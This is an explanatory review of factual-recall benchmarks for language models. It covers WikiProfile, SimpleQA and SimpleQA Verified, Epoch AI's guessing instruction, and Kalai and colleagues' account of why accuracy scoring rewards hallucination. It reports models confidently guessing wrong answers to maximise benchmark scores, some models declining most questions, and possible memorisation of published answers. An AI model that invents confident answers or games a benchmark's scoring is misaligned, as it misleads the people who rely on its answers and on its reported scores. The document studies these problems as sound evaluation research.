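Even when guessing is ruled out, a correct completion doesn't show how firmly the model has stored the fact. WikiProfile classifies each fact as encoded or not, but a model may store some facts more weakly than others. It might recall a weakly stored fact when a whole paragraph points to the answer, but not when the prompt is a short question. If so, the encoding tasks are an easy test of memory, the knowledge questions are a hard one, and the "lost key" is a weakly learned fact. The results fit this explanation as well as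 they fit the idea that the model has stored the fact completely but cannot reach it. The difference matters in practice because more repetition in training should strengthen a weakly stored fact.

### The popularity gap

Calderon and colleagues used the source article's page views as a proxy for popularity and compared the most popular fifth of facts with the least popular fifth. The recall columns cover only the facts that each model encoded.

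| Model | Encoded: popular | Encoded: obscure | Directly recalled: popular | Directly recalled: obscure | Recalled with or without thinking: popular | Recalled with or without thinking: obscure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.4% | 90.7% | 77.8% | 52.9% | 93.8% | 79.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.1% | 91.8% | 78.7% | 59.2% | 87.3% | 71.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.5% | 94.5% | 84.7% | 63.3% | 92.4% | 80.6% |

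For GPT-5, the gap between popular and obscure facts is about 8 points in encoding and 25 in direct recall. The researchers conclude that leading models store rare facts but have difficulty recalling them. Wrong answers about obscure subjects on PopQA and similar tests, which had looked like missing knowledge, may therefore be failures of recall.

The gap between popular and obscure facts is clearly larger for recall in percentage points, but larger for encoding in relative terms. GPT-5's rate of direct recall failure roughly doubled, from 22% on popular facts to 47% on obscure ones, while its rate of encoding failure rose almost sixfold, from 1.6% to 9.3%. Encoding rates this close to 100% leave little room for a gap in percentage points, so a harder encoding test might well show a larger one. Most of GPT-5's errors on obscure facts are still recall failures.

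The pattern does not extend to the three smallest Gemma models, whose recall gap was not much larger than their encoding gap.

### Recognising the answer to a reverse question

The reversal curse appears in WikiProfile too, where nearly all of the 13 models did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones. The disadvantage disappeared when the questions were multiple-choice, and nine of the models did better on the reverse questions.

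| Model | Direct question | Reverse question | Direct, multiple choice | Reverse, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83.0% | 74.0% | 86.0% | 90.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.9% | 77.4% | 85.1% | 92.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88.9% | 83.0% | 96.2% | 96.0% |

The figures are shares of encoded facts. The difference in the first two columns remained when the researchers included facts that a model had not encoded, and when they compared only answers of the same type, such as people or places.

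The multiple-choice results do not establish Calderon and colleagues' inference that models store the link in both directions and merely fail to recall it in one. When "Oasis" appears among the options, a model can go from Oasis to the Boardwalk, the order it learned, and match the club to the question. It never has to produce the band's name from the club's. A correct choice therefore shows that the parameters store the fact, but not that they store the link in both directions.

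The wrong options may also differ in difficulty between direct and reverse questions. One fact in the dataset concerns the band Love and Money, formed by the bassist Bobby Paterson and three former members of Friends Again. The answer to the direct question is the bassist, and two of the wrong options are his bandmates. The answer to the reverse question is the band, and one wrong option is Friends Again, which the question rules out. Such differences might explain why GPT-4.1 did slightly worse on direct questions than on reverse ones when the answer was among the options.

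### What thinking recovers

Thinking helped models trained to reason recover 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but not directly recalled, including 64% for GPT-5 and 58% for Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-4.1, which was not trained to reason, recovered about a third of such facts when told to think step by step.

Calderon and colleagues consider three explanations for why thinking helps models recall facts. The first is that thinking may make responses more varied, so that one of the eight is more likely to be right by luck. That would not help much here, since a model has to be right more than half the time on all four questions. The second is that thinking may let a model work out the answer from other facts, as in the chain from Oasis to Manchester to the Boardwalk. The third is that it may bring up related details that make the stored answer easier to produce. They favour the third because the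 questions need no deduction and because thinking recovered only 5–20% of the facts that models had not encoded.

The comparison is suggestive, but it rests on few facts for the best models. Gemini 3 Pro had only about 40 unencoded facts, and thinking recovered around six of them. Unencoded facts are also harder in general, and the researchers acknowledge that a model that lacks a fact may also lack the related facts needed to infer it.

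The recovery rates probably overstate somewhat how much thinking adds. A fact near the pass mark can fail in one run and pass in the next by chance, and the profiles count a pass with thinking as a recovery. They do not subtract facts that passed without thinking but failed with it. Running the models twice without thinking would show how much of the gain is due to chance.

Thinking added more points where direct recall was weakest. GPT-5 gained 26 points on obscure facts and 16 on popular ones, which narrowed the gap between them from 25 points to 14.5. But obscure facts also had more failures to recover. Thinking recovered 56% of those failures, compared with 72% of the failures on popular facts, so it does not seem especially suited to obscure facts. It recovered almost equal shares of the failures on reverse and direct questions, at 73% and 71%.

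Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, also found that reasoning lets models answer simple factual questions that they could almost never answer without it. Two of the researchers worked on both papers, so the second is not fully independent support. Gekhman and colleagues also found that when a model invents some of the related facts it recalls while reasoning, its final answer is more likely to be wrong. Choosing reasoning that contained no false statements improved accuracy.

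Reasoning may be able to improve recall further. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested four reasoning models on two older sets of closed-book questions, with and without an added instruction to think step by step. It concluded that the models do not reason in the way that best helps recall unless they are prompted or trained to. But thinking takes time and computation, and Calderon and colleagues point out that nobody yet knows how to tell in advance which questions need it.

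### Stored facts and model size

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* found that a model's accuracy on obscure facts depends heavily on its number of parameters. WikiProfile's results seem to conflict with this, since the leading models have stored almost all of its facts and mainly need to recall them better. But the two datasets sample different facts. WikiProfile's come from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles, and Calderon and colleagues looked for facts that models were likely to have encoded, so that even small models would have some to recall. The harder tiers of *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* consist of questions that weaker models had missed.

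Larger models also encoded more facts in WikiProfile. Among Gemma models, the share rose from 14% at 1 billion parameters to 76% at 27 billion, and only the larger commercial models came close to the maximum. Claude Opus 4.1's large gain from reasoning suggests that recall failures may account for some of the size trend in Li's results.

Calderon and Yona (2026) write in *Empty shelves or lost keys?*, a later summary for Google Research, that leading models "encode nearly all facts". That holds for facts prominent enough to appear at the top of a Wikipedia article. Even among those articles, encoding failures were several times as common in the least-read fifth as in the most-read fifth. They probably account for a larger share of errors on facts that Wikipedia mentions only in passing or not at all. For those facts, a larger model or more training text may still help more than better recall.

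## SimpleQA and SimpleQA Verified: hard questions with the option to decline

WikiProfile provides little evidence about abstention. SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in October 2024, provides more. Its questions are hard because OpenAI chose ones that leading models of the time got wrong. In September 2025, Google researchers reduced SimpleQA to a cleaner set of 1,000 questions called SimpleQA Verified.

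### Writing questions that GPT-4 missed

OpenAI hired people to browse the web and write questions with a single, lasting answer. One question asks who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno), and another asks for the full name of the woman the linguist Bernard Comrie married in 1985 (Akiko Kumahira).

Wei and colleagues report that each writer also read four responses to the question from OpenAI models and could keep the question only if at least one response was wrong, a method called adversarial selection. For most of the work, all four responses came from versions of GPT-4. Towards the end, OpenAI replaced one of these models with GPT-3.5 so that the set would include slightly easier questions and give more information about small models.

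A second person then answered each question without seeing the first answer. A question stayed in the dataset only if the two answers matched and the sources came from at least two websites. As a final check, a third person answered 1,000 of the questions and matched the reference answer 94.4% of the time. Of the 56 mismatches, 15 were mistakes by the grader and 13 were mistakes by the third person. The other 28 were due to faults in the questions, which led to the estimate that about 3% of SimpleQA is faulty. One faulty question asked when the Pacific National Exhibition displayed John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce, which it did in both 2014 and 2015.

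This check would miss an error that all three people copied from the same page. This could plausibly happen, since Wikipedia is a source for about 3,500 of the 4,326 questions.

### What adversarial selection does to the scores

Even mild selection of this kind can greatly change an error rate. Suppose that 80% of the questions in a pool are easy and the rest are hard, and that a model has a 99% chance of answering an easy question correctly and a 20% chance of answering a hard one correctly. The model gets 83% of the pool right. If we keep only the questions that it gets wrong in at least one of four independent attempts, an easy question has a 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 4%, chance of staying in the set, and a hard one has a 1 − 0.2⁴, or more than 99%, chance. Hard questions now make up 86% of the set, and the same model scores 31%.

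SimpleQA's writers also knew the rule and presumably looked for obscure facts from the start. An error rate on SimpleQA therefore cannot be used to estimate how often a model gets ordinary questions wrong. *The FACTS Leaderboard* starts its closed-book part from questions that many users have shown interest in, but then removes those that models answered easily, so its error rates have the same limitation.

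The selection also over-represents questions that GPT-4 models missed. Wei and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude models partly to see whether the questions were hard only for OpenAI's. Claude's scores were low too, so the questions are hard in general. But the comparison between the two companies may still be unfair, because nobody selected questions for Claude's failures.

Selecting questions that models miss may also raise the share with wrong reference answers, as in the hardest tier of *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) measured this effect on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. On images selected because models had failed on them, 36 other models were 22% accurate, and about half of their errors were on images with wrong labels. Their accuracy was 44% on the selected images with verified labels. SimpleQA collected its second and third rounds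 of answers after selecting the questions, so those rounds should have caught many such errors.

SimpleQA has no popularity label, so it can't show how accuracy changes with popularity. Adding page views would only partly fix this, because some questions ask for an obscure detail about a famous subject. One asks for the exact date Carrie Underwood's album *Cry Pretty* was certified Gold in the US.

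### Results at launch

The table shows the percentages that Wei and colleagues reported for seven models in 2024. Attempted accuracy is calculated from the other columns.

| Model | Accuracy | Wrong share | Declined | Attempted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1 | 19.6 | 75.3 | 21 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 23.5 | 36.9 | 39.6 | 39 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9 | 36.1 | 35.0 | 44 |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.6 | 90.5 | 0.9 | 9 |
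| GPT-4o | 38.2 | 60.8 | 1.0 | 39 |
| o1-mini | 8.1 | 63.4 | 28.5 | 11 |
| o1-preview | 42.7 | 48.1 | 9.2 | 47 |

Every model gave more wrong answers than correct ones, which is unsurprising given how OpenAI chose the questions. Larger models did much better than smaller ones from the same company.

The companies' models differed most in how often they declined. GPT-4o gave 9 more correct answers per hundred questions than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but also 25 more wrong ones. Their F-scores were close, at 38.4 and 35.0, and Sonnet would score higher with any penalty above about 0.38 points per wrong answer. A model that declined often could still be unreliable when it answered. Claude 3 Haiku declined three-quarters of the questions and still got about four-fifths of its attempts wrong.

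The two o1 models, which reason before answering, declined more often than the corresponding GPT-4o models. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) suggests that reasoning may help a model recognise when it does not know an answer. In line with this, o1-mini declined 28 percentage points more often than GPT-4o mini at almost the same accuracy, so nearly all of its extra refusals replaced wrong answers. But the models also differ in their training, and OpenAI's later reasoning model o3 answered almost every question.

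### Stated confidence and repeated answers

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, three-quarters of the answers it gives with 75% confidence should be right. Such a model could reasonably use its confidence to decide when to abstain. Wei and colleagues tested the calibration of GPT-4o, o1-preview and the smaller version of each in two ways.

In the first test, the models gave a best guess and a confidence score from 0% to 100%, and the researchers calculated accuracy within each of 15 confidence bands. Accuracy rose with stated confidence but stayed well below it, so the models were consistently overconfident. The two larger models were better calibrated than the two smaller ones.

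In the second test, each model answered every question 100 times, with some randomness in the responses, and the frequency of its most common answer served as a measure of confidence. If a model names Michio Sugeno 70 times out of 100, good calibration means that answers with this frequency are right about 70% of the time. Accuracy rose with frequency in all four models, and for o1-preview the two were roughly equal. The frequency of o1-preview's answers was therefore a better guide to their accuracy than its stated confidence, but generating 100 responses to every question would be expensive in ordinary use.

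Adversarial selection makes the overconfidence look worse than it would on ordinary questions. If a model states 90% confidence on 100 questions and gets 90 right, it is perfectly calibrated on them. But if researchers kept only the 10 it missed, and it gave the same answers again, its accuracy at 90% confidence would fall to zero. OpenAI's selection was much milder, since it kept a question if at least one of four responses was wrong, but it distorts the result in the same direction. This distortion probably affects GPT-4o more than o1-preview, because GPT-4 models supplied most of the responses.

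In the frequency test, Wei and colleagues grouped answers by string matching, so "23 October 2018" and "October 23, 2018" would count as different answers. This lowers an answer's measured frequency, which can make an overconfident model look better calibrated than it is.

### From 4,326 questions to 1,000

Haas and colleagues found that SimpleQA contained many near-duplicates, which they attribute to poor incentives for the people who wrote the questions. For instance, 119 questions were about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities. A model's score could shift by up to 2.7 points depending on whether it knew those dates. The table shows how the researchers reduced the set and how the F-score of Gemini 2.5 Pro, then Google's leading model, changed as they did.

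| Step | Questions left | Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score |
|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 | 55.1 |
| Keep one question per source page | 3,095 | 54.3 |
| Remove questions with similar meanings | 2,871 | 54.4 |
| Remove questions with similar wording | 2,664 | 54.4 |
| Remove questions whose source sites restrict use by AI companies | 1,855 | 55.0 |
| Balance answer types and topics | 1,218 | 54.0 |
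| Resolve conflicting sources, non-numeric answers | 1,117 | 56.1 |
| Resolve conflicting sources, numeric answers | 1,073 | 56.5 |
| Accept a range of values for numeric answers | 1,073 | 58.4 |
| Remove questions that were too easy | 1,000 | 55.6 |

The balancing step reduced the share of questions with a date as the answer, which was 33% in the original set and is 22% in the finished one.

Haas and colleagues also made the set harder. When choosing among similar questions, they preferred one that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered incorrectly. In the last step, they dropped 73 questions that all the leading models had answered correctly, to leave more room for improvement. The average score across 13 models was almost the same as on the original set, because removing easy questions offset the increase in scores from removing faulty ones.

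This second selection probably affected some models more than others. GPT-4o's F-score was 3.5 points lower than on the original set, Claude Opus 4's was 4.0 points lower and Claude Sonnet 4's was 4.4 points lower, all statistically significant drops. GPT-4o was one of the models used to select the questions, and the two Claude models are successors of another. None of the other ten models had a significant drop, and o4-mini's score rose by 2.9 points.

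Haas and colleagues looked for conflicting sources by comparing the original reference pages with answers from models that could search the web. They removed 145 of the remaining 1,218 questions, or 12%, and corrected others. That is four times OpenAI's estimate of the share of faulty questions, but the two figures measure different things. Haas and colleagues removed questions whose sources disagreed, even when the reference answer may have been right. They had also repeatedly favoured questions that three models had missed, which would have increased the share of faulty ones.

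Some errors remain in SimpleQA Verified. One of the six example questions that Haas and colleagues print is about the latitude of Lilongwe, Malawi, and the answer given is 33.7738. That is the city's longitude. Its latitude is about 14 degrees south, so the grader would mark the correct answer wrong. The overall error rate can't be inferred from a single case, and the researchers don't estimate it.

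### Changes to the grader

The original grader required a number to be correct to the last significant figure of the reference answer. SimpleQA Verified gives each numeric answer an acceptable range. Counts up to 50 generally have to be exact, numbers from 51 to 10,000 can be off by about 1%, and larger ones can be off by about 5%. This change alone raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score by 1.9 points.

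The ranges reasonably allow for sources that differ slightly, but a model can also get credit for a good estimate. One question asks for the exact number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018, and the grader accepts anything from about 2.01 million to 2.22 million.

The new instructions also change how hedging is graded. A response that lists several candidate answers without settling on one now counts as "not attempted", whereas it originally counted as incorrect. This lowers the share of incorrect answers for a model that often hedges, even if its responses stay the same.

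Finally, the grader must judge only the part of the response that answers the question. In one example, a model stated that extreme heat had led the organisers of the 1989 Cape Town Cycle Tour to shorten the route to 103 kilometres. The reference answer is 105, with an accepted range of 103 to 107, so the response counts as correct whether or not the claim about the heat is true. This rule makes sense for a test of one fact, but the score does not reflect false details around a correct answer.

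### Results on the smaller set

| Model | Accuracy | Wrong share | Declined | Attempted accuracy | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3 | 43.6 | 1.1 | 55.9 | 55.6 |
| GPT-5 | 50.9 | 43.7 | 5.4 | 53.8 | 52.3 |
| o3 | 51.6 | 47.7 | 0.7 | 52.0 | 51.9 |
| GPT-4o | 34.4 | 62.6 | 3.0 | 35.5 | 34.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 19.2 | 16.3 | 64.5 | 54.1 | 28.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 17.3 | 23.1 | 59.6 | 42.8 | 24.6 |
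| o4-mini | 23.0 | 73.5 | 3.5 | 23.8 | 23.4 |

These results are percentages from September 2025, and the share of wrong answers is calculated from the reported figures. With 1,000 questions, an accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about 3 points either way, twice as large as with the original 4,326 questions. The gap between GPT-5 and o3 is therefore too small to show which model is more accurate.

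The results seem reproducible. Inspect Evals tested GPT-5 nano later that month and found an accuracy of 10.8%, compared with 10.2% in the original paper. The model attempted 42.2% of the questions both times.

GPT-5 mini and o4-mini have almost the same F-score, although o4-mini gave more than three times as many wrong answers. OpenAI has also used this pair to contrast caution with guessing.

Claude Opus 4's result is harder to interpret because it answered only about a third of the questions. When it did answer, it was right about as often as GPT-5. Requiring it to answer every question would raise its accuracy from 19% to about 54% if it had declined more or less at random, but would barely raise it if it had declined mostly the questions it would have got wrong.

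By December 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) had reported accuracies of 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro and 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Gemini 2.5 Pro figure is within a point of the one in the table, so most of the 17.6-point gain probably comes from the newer model, not a change in the test.

### Removing the reason to decline

Instructing a model to guess would help separate its knowledge from its caution. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has run SimpleQA Verified this way since 27 August 2026. After each question, it adds an instruction that begins "This is a guessing game, not a test." It then tells the model that wrong answers carry no penalty and asks for its single best guess. Epoch AI chose this wording after testing nine candidate instructions, as well as the question alone, on 12 models.

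Before the change, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64% and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. Haiku's accuracy therefore could not exceed 18%. Across the models Epoch AI retested, the average refusal rate fell from 15% to under 1%.

Epoch AI reports accuracy instead of the F-score, though with so few refusals the two would be almost identical. Its scores are a fairer comparison of what models know, but they no longer measure whether a model abstains when it should. They also include lucky guesses. A model is unlikely to guess the exact date an album was certified, but it might well guess that the painter George Frederic Watts was 30 years older than his first wife, since 30 is a round and plausible number.

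The old and new scores measure different things, so Epoch AI retired the old ones. Testing a model both with the option to decline and with instructions to guess would be more informative than either score alone. For example, a model might decline 640 of 1,000 questions when given the option. If it gets only 50 of those 640 right when told to guess, it mostly declined questions it couldn't answer. If it gets 300 right, it could have answered many of the questions it declined.

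### Published answers

SimpleQA's questions and answers have been on the web since 2024, and SimpleQA Verified reuses them. A model could therefore score well by having memorised the answers. Epoch AI suspects that this happened with Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Instruct.

Google's figures for Gemini 3 Pro offer some evidence that the general improvement is real. The share of SimpleQA Verified questions that it did not answer correctly was 39% lower than for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google DeepMind reports a similar 35% fall in the error rate on the closed-book part of *The FACTS Leaderboard*, which has different questions. Memorising SimpleQA's answers would not explain such a large improvement on the other test. However, both tests come from Google, so results on an independent set of new questions would be stronger evidence.

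Models with access to search can find the answers without having memorised them. Haas and colleagues report that models with tools get almost everything right on SimpleQA Verified, so they recommend it only for closed-book tests. Some of those correct answers may come from a copy of the dataset rather than a page about the subject. Scale Labs' *Search-Time Data Contamination* examined this kind of leak in models that search the web. When the researchers blocked Hugging Face, which hosts many public datasets, accuracy on the affected questions fell by about 15%. They also found signs that the answers leak from other places, so blocking one site may not be enough.

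## Why rare facts and accuracy scores lead models to guess

On SimpleQA Verified, o4-mini guessed at almost every question, while GPT-5 mini declined most of them. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) trace guessing to two causes in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. First, learning to predict text leaves a model unable to tell true from false on facts that rarely or never appear in that text. Second, developers then judge models by accuracy, which rewards guessing but never abstaining.

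Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) first published the theory in a preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, when three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI. They also proposed stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question itself. The version published in *Nature* in April 2026 calls this an "open rubric" and adds the first tests of it, on four leading models.

### Estimating how many facts a model never saw

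A model can learn spelling from examples because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays don't, so knowing a thousand people's birthdays doesn't help it predict another person's. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave a different wrong date each time.

A model may memorise a date that appears only once in its training data, but it cannot work out one that is missing. Nobody can count the missing dates directly, but Alan Turing devised a way to estimate such missing items, which I. J. Good published in 1953. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next item will be new is the share of items in the sample that occur exactly once.

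Suppose a training text contains ten statements of birthdays: five of Einstein's, three of Marie Curie's, and one each for two obscure people. Two of the ten statements are about people mentioned only once, so the estimated chance that the next statement is about somebody new is 20%. If you remove one of the ten at random, there is a 20% chance that the other nine don't mention the same person, because this happens only for the two obscure people. The next statement relates to the existing ten much as the removed statement relates to the other nine, so the same estimate applies.

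The share of facts seen once can therefore be used to estimate the share never seen. A proof in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* illustrates this with an imaginary model that memorises every fact it sees, even once. Its share of wrong answers is still close to the share of facts seen once, because it has to guess about the facts it never saw.

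### The lower bound

The theorem concerns a model fresh from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict a large body of text. It assumes that each question has one correct answer, which is random and unrelated to the answers to other questions. It also assumes that the training text contains no errors and that later questions come up as often as they do in that text. Then, with a probability of at least 99%,

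wrong share ≥ *s* − 2/*m* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

Here *N* is the number of training examples, and *s* is the number of questions answered exactly once in the text, divided by *N*. *m* is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. The third term allows for chance variation in the sample.

The last term, δ, measures calibration. For the set of all responses to which the model gives a probability above 1/*m*, δ is the difference between how often the model produces a response in the set and how often one occurs in the source of the text. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because a model that gives these responses too much or too little total probability could predict the text better by rescaling their probabilities.

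If *s* is 20%, *N* is 100 million and δ is zero, the bound is 20 − 0.5 − 1.5, or 18%. With a million examples, the allowance for luck grows from 1.5 to almost 12 points and the bound drops to 7.7%. As *N* grows very large, the allowance approaches zero and the bound approaches about 19.5%.

The proof uses the model to classify single statements, half of them true and half random errors. It counts a statement as accepted if the model gives it a probability above 1/*m*. Kalai and colleagues show that the share of wrong answers a model generates is at least about twice the share of statements it misclassifies.

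If the training text never gave a person's birthday, a model may spread its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date then gets 1/365, just below the judge's threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects them all. It is therefore wrong about the true statements, which make up half of those it sees. When the same model has to name a date, it is wrong 364 times out of 365. If a fifth of the questions concern such people and there are no errors on the rest, the judge errs on about 10% of statements and the model on about 20% of questions.

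### What the bound leaves out

The 20% figure is an illustration, since developers of leading models keep their training text private. Kalai and colleagues report that later experiments by Miao and Kearns largely agree with the predicted relationship. Real facts are less random than birthdays. PopQA showed that an obscure place name can reveal its country, so a model can do better than the bound on such questions.

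Models can still give wrong answers when the bound is zero. Country capitals appear many times in any large text, and models rarely get them wrong. The titles of books and articles also tend to appear many times, on personal pages, in CVs and in other works' references, yet models have long invented titles that don't exist. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may store titles less well than a database does. The bound also misses failures of recall. GPT-5 had stored almost all the facts in the WikiProfile dataset but still failed to recall many of them.

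The bound does not require a model that abstains to make errors. A model that always replies "I don't know" makes none, and its δ is so large that the right-hand side of the bound is negative. Kalai and colleagues give a more useful example, a program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator, and declines everything else. They conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for models that match the statistics of their training text.

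Adding more refusals to the training text would not be enough to stop a model from guessing. Suppose half of all birthday questions in the text are met with a refusal. A model that matches the text would also decline half of the questions about people it has no information on, and guess at the other half. It would copy how often writers decline, regardless of which facts it has learned. Later training has to teach it to distinguish the facts it has learned from those it hasn't.

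### Why a guess never lowers accuracy

Under accuracy scoring, a correct answer scores 1 point, while a wrong answer or a refusal scores 0. If a model's chance of being right is *p*, it scores *p* points on average by answering and 0 by refusing. Even guessing a birthday at random, which is right about once in 365 tries, scores higher on average than refusing.

Now let a wrong answer cost *k* points. Answering earns *p* − *k*(1 − *p*) on average, which is above zero only if

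*p* > *k*/(1 + *k*).

| Penalty *k* | Answer only if confidence exceeds | Expected score at 60% confidence | Expected score at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 | −1.0 |

The preprint gives a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its formula gives 3, the value printed in *Nature*. AA-Omniscience uses a penalty of 1. No single penalty suits every question, because some errors do more harm than others. Kalai and colleagues contrast inventing a meaning for an acronym with inventing a weight limit for a lift.

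The researchers also checked how ten influential benchmarks treat a refusal. Nine gave it no credit. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade responses to real users from 1 to 10. Its instructions suggest 5 or 6 for a fair response with factual errors and 3 or 4 for one that doesn't help the user, so a refusal could score below a hallucination. The sample is small and comes from mid-2025 leaderboards, but it includes several benchmarks that companies routinely report when they launch a model.

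### One pair of models, scored three ways

OpenAI's blog post *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), which accompanied the preprint, compares gpt-5-thinking-mini with the older o4-mini on SimpleQA. For the *Nature* version of the paper, Kalai and colleagues reran both models, first with the question alone and then with an added instruction to make a best guess.

| Test | Model | Accuracy | Wrong share | Declined |
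|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| Rerun, question alone | GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| Rerun, question alone | o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| Rerun, told to guess | GPT-5-mini | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| Rerun, told to guess | o4-mini | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

In OpenAI's original figures, o4-mini's accuracy is two percentage points higher, but it gives almost three times as many wrong answers. Deducting more than 2/49 of a point (about 0.04) for each wrong answer would reverse the ranking.

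The rerun is more informative because it shows how GPT-5-mini does on questions it had declined. When told to guess, it attempted about 62 more questions per hundred but got only 5.8 more right. Assuming its earlier answers stayed much the same, it was right on roughly 9% of the extra attempts, compared with 43% of the questions it had originally chosen to answer. It had mostly been right to decline, but accuracy scoring counted every refusal as a failure. When both models guessed, GPT-5-mini scored slightly higher.

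### Testing whether models respond to the stakes

In an open-rubric evaluation, the prompt states how the grader will score errors and refusals. A good model should guess freely when errors carry no penalty and decline more often as the penalty rises. In most of their instructions, Kalai and colleagues reward abstaining instead of penalizing errors. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a refusal 0.75 and a wrong answer 0, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% confident. The same threshold applies if a wrong answer loses 3 points and a refusal earns 0.

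Researchers tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions, with and without a simple check against hallucination. In the check, a model answers each question twice and judges whether its answers agree. It gives the first answer if they do and abstains if they don't.

When the prompt gave no scoring rule, the check worked well but looked bad when measured by accuracy. The shares of wrong answers below are calculated from the paper's accuracies and net scores, so they may be off by a point because of rounding.

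| Model | Wrong share | Wrong share with check | Accuracy | Accuracy with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 28% | 9% | 71% | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 44% | 14% | 49% | 42% |
| Grok 4 | 47% | 15% | 49% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30% | 20% | 37% | 34% |

With the check, GPT-5 gave 7 fewer correct answers and 30 fewer wrong ones per hundred questions. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the check for all four models.

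Stating the scoring rule in the prompt removed the conflict. The next table gives accuracy when the stated penalty for an error was 0, and the net score when it was 1.

| Model | Accuracy, no penalty | With check | Net score, penalty of 1 | With check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 73% | 46 | 55 |
| GPT-5 | 50% | 51% | 18 | 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 51% | 22 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46% | 47% | 14 | 17 |

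The small gains in accuracy came from a version of the check that doesn't abstain. When errors carry no penalty, the check picks the better of the two answers, so it could hardly have lowered accuracy much. This switch is legitimate, because a model can make it only if it knows the scoring rule, but the version that abstains can still lower accuracy. With a penalty of 1, that version had raised the net score even when the prompt didn't include any information about scoring.

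The models adjusted to the stated stakes, but not enough. Telling them about the penalty of 1 raised GPT-5's net score from 5 to 18 and Grok 4's from 2 to 22. In every case but one, a model abstained more as the required confidence rose. Yet at penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so each would have scored higher by declining every question. SimpleQA's adversarial selection probably exaggerates this overconfidence.

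### Would people use a model that abstains?

Wei Xing, who teaches at the University of Sheffield, objects that the remedy would drive users away. He estimates that a model that weighed its confidence before answering might say "I don't know" about a third of the time, according to Science Norway's *Why does AI keep making things up that aren't true?*. In an article that Stuff republished, he adds that weighing confidence takes more computation than guessing, and that cheaper hardware would not remove the difference.

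OpenAI had already argued in its blog post that a model needs much less computation to judge its own confidence than to be accurate. For example, a small model that cannot process Māori can easily decline a question in Māori. That is the easiest case, though, and the check in the *Nature* experiment needed two answers and a comparison for each question. The number of refusals depends on the questions, so a model that declines a third of SimpleQA won't necessarily decline a third of what people ordinarily ask. It can also offer a guess and label it as one.

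A harder problem is that ordinary users rarely state a penalty for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues concede this, and also that tests without a stated penalty are closer to real use. They compare a model to a student who guesses in exams and is more careful elsewhere, but their experiment does not test whether a model's behaviour in tests carries over to ordinary use. GPT-5's net score jumped once the penalty was stated, which, if anything, suggests that good behaviour under a stated rule may not appear without one.

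### Scoring rules or training methods

Several critics think training is the main cause. Astral Codex Ten's *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* argues that predicting the next word is already guessing, and that models are rewarded for being right but not punished for being wrong. The claim about punishment is inaccurate, because pretraining does penalise a model for putting its probability on the wrong word. But a model can't decline to make a prediction during pretraining, and the essay's main point agrees with the first half of Kalai and colleagues' argument.

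Later stages of training can also reward confidence. Many developers train a reward model to predict how people would rate responses, then train the language model to score well on it. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that raters often prefer fluent, confident answers to hedged ones, so a plausible invention scores higher than an admission of ignorance. Chris Hay, an IBM engineer quoted in IBM's *The hidden incentives driving AI hallucinations*, blames reinforcement learning more generally, because it rewards right answers but not "I don't know".

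These accounts conflict with Kalai and colleagues' less than they seem to. A training reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else is accuracy scoring, so it favours guessing for the same reason. But a training reward changes the model directly, while a leaderboard affects it only through its developers' choices. OpenAI acknowledges that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". Developers can also resist leaderboard pressure. Claude Opus 4.5 declined about a third of SimpleQA's questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini about half, although both models appeared while accuracy dominated the leaderboards.

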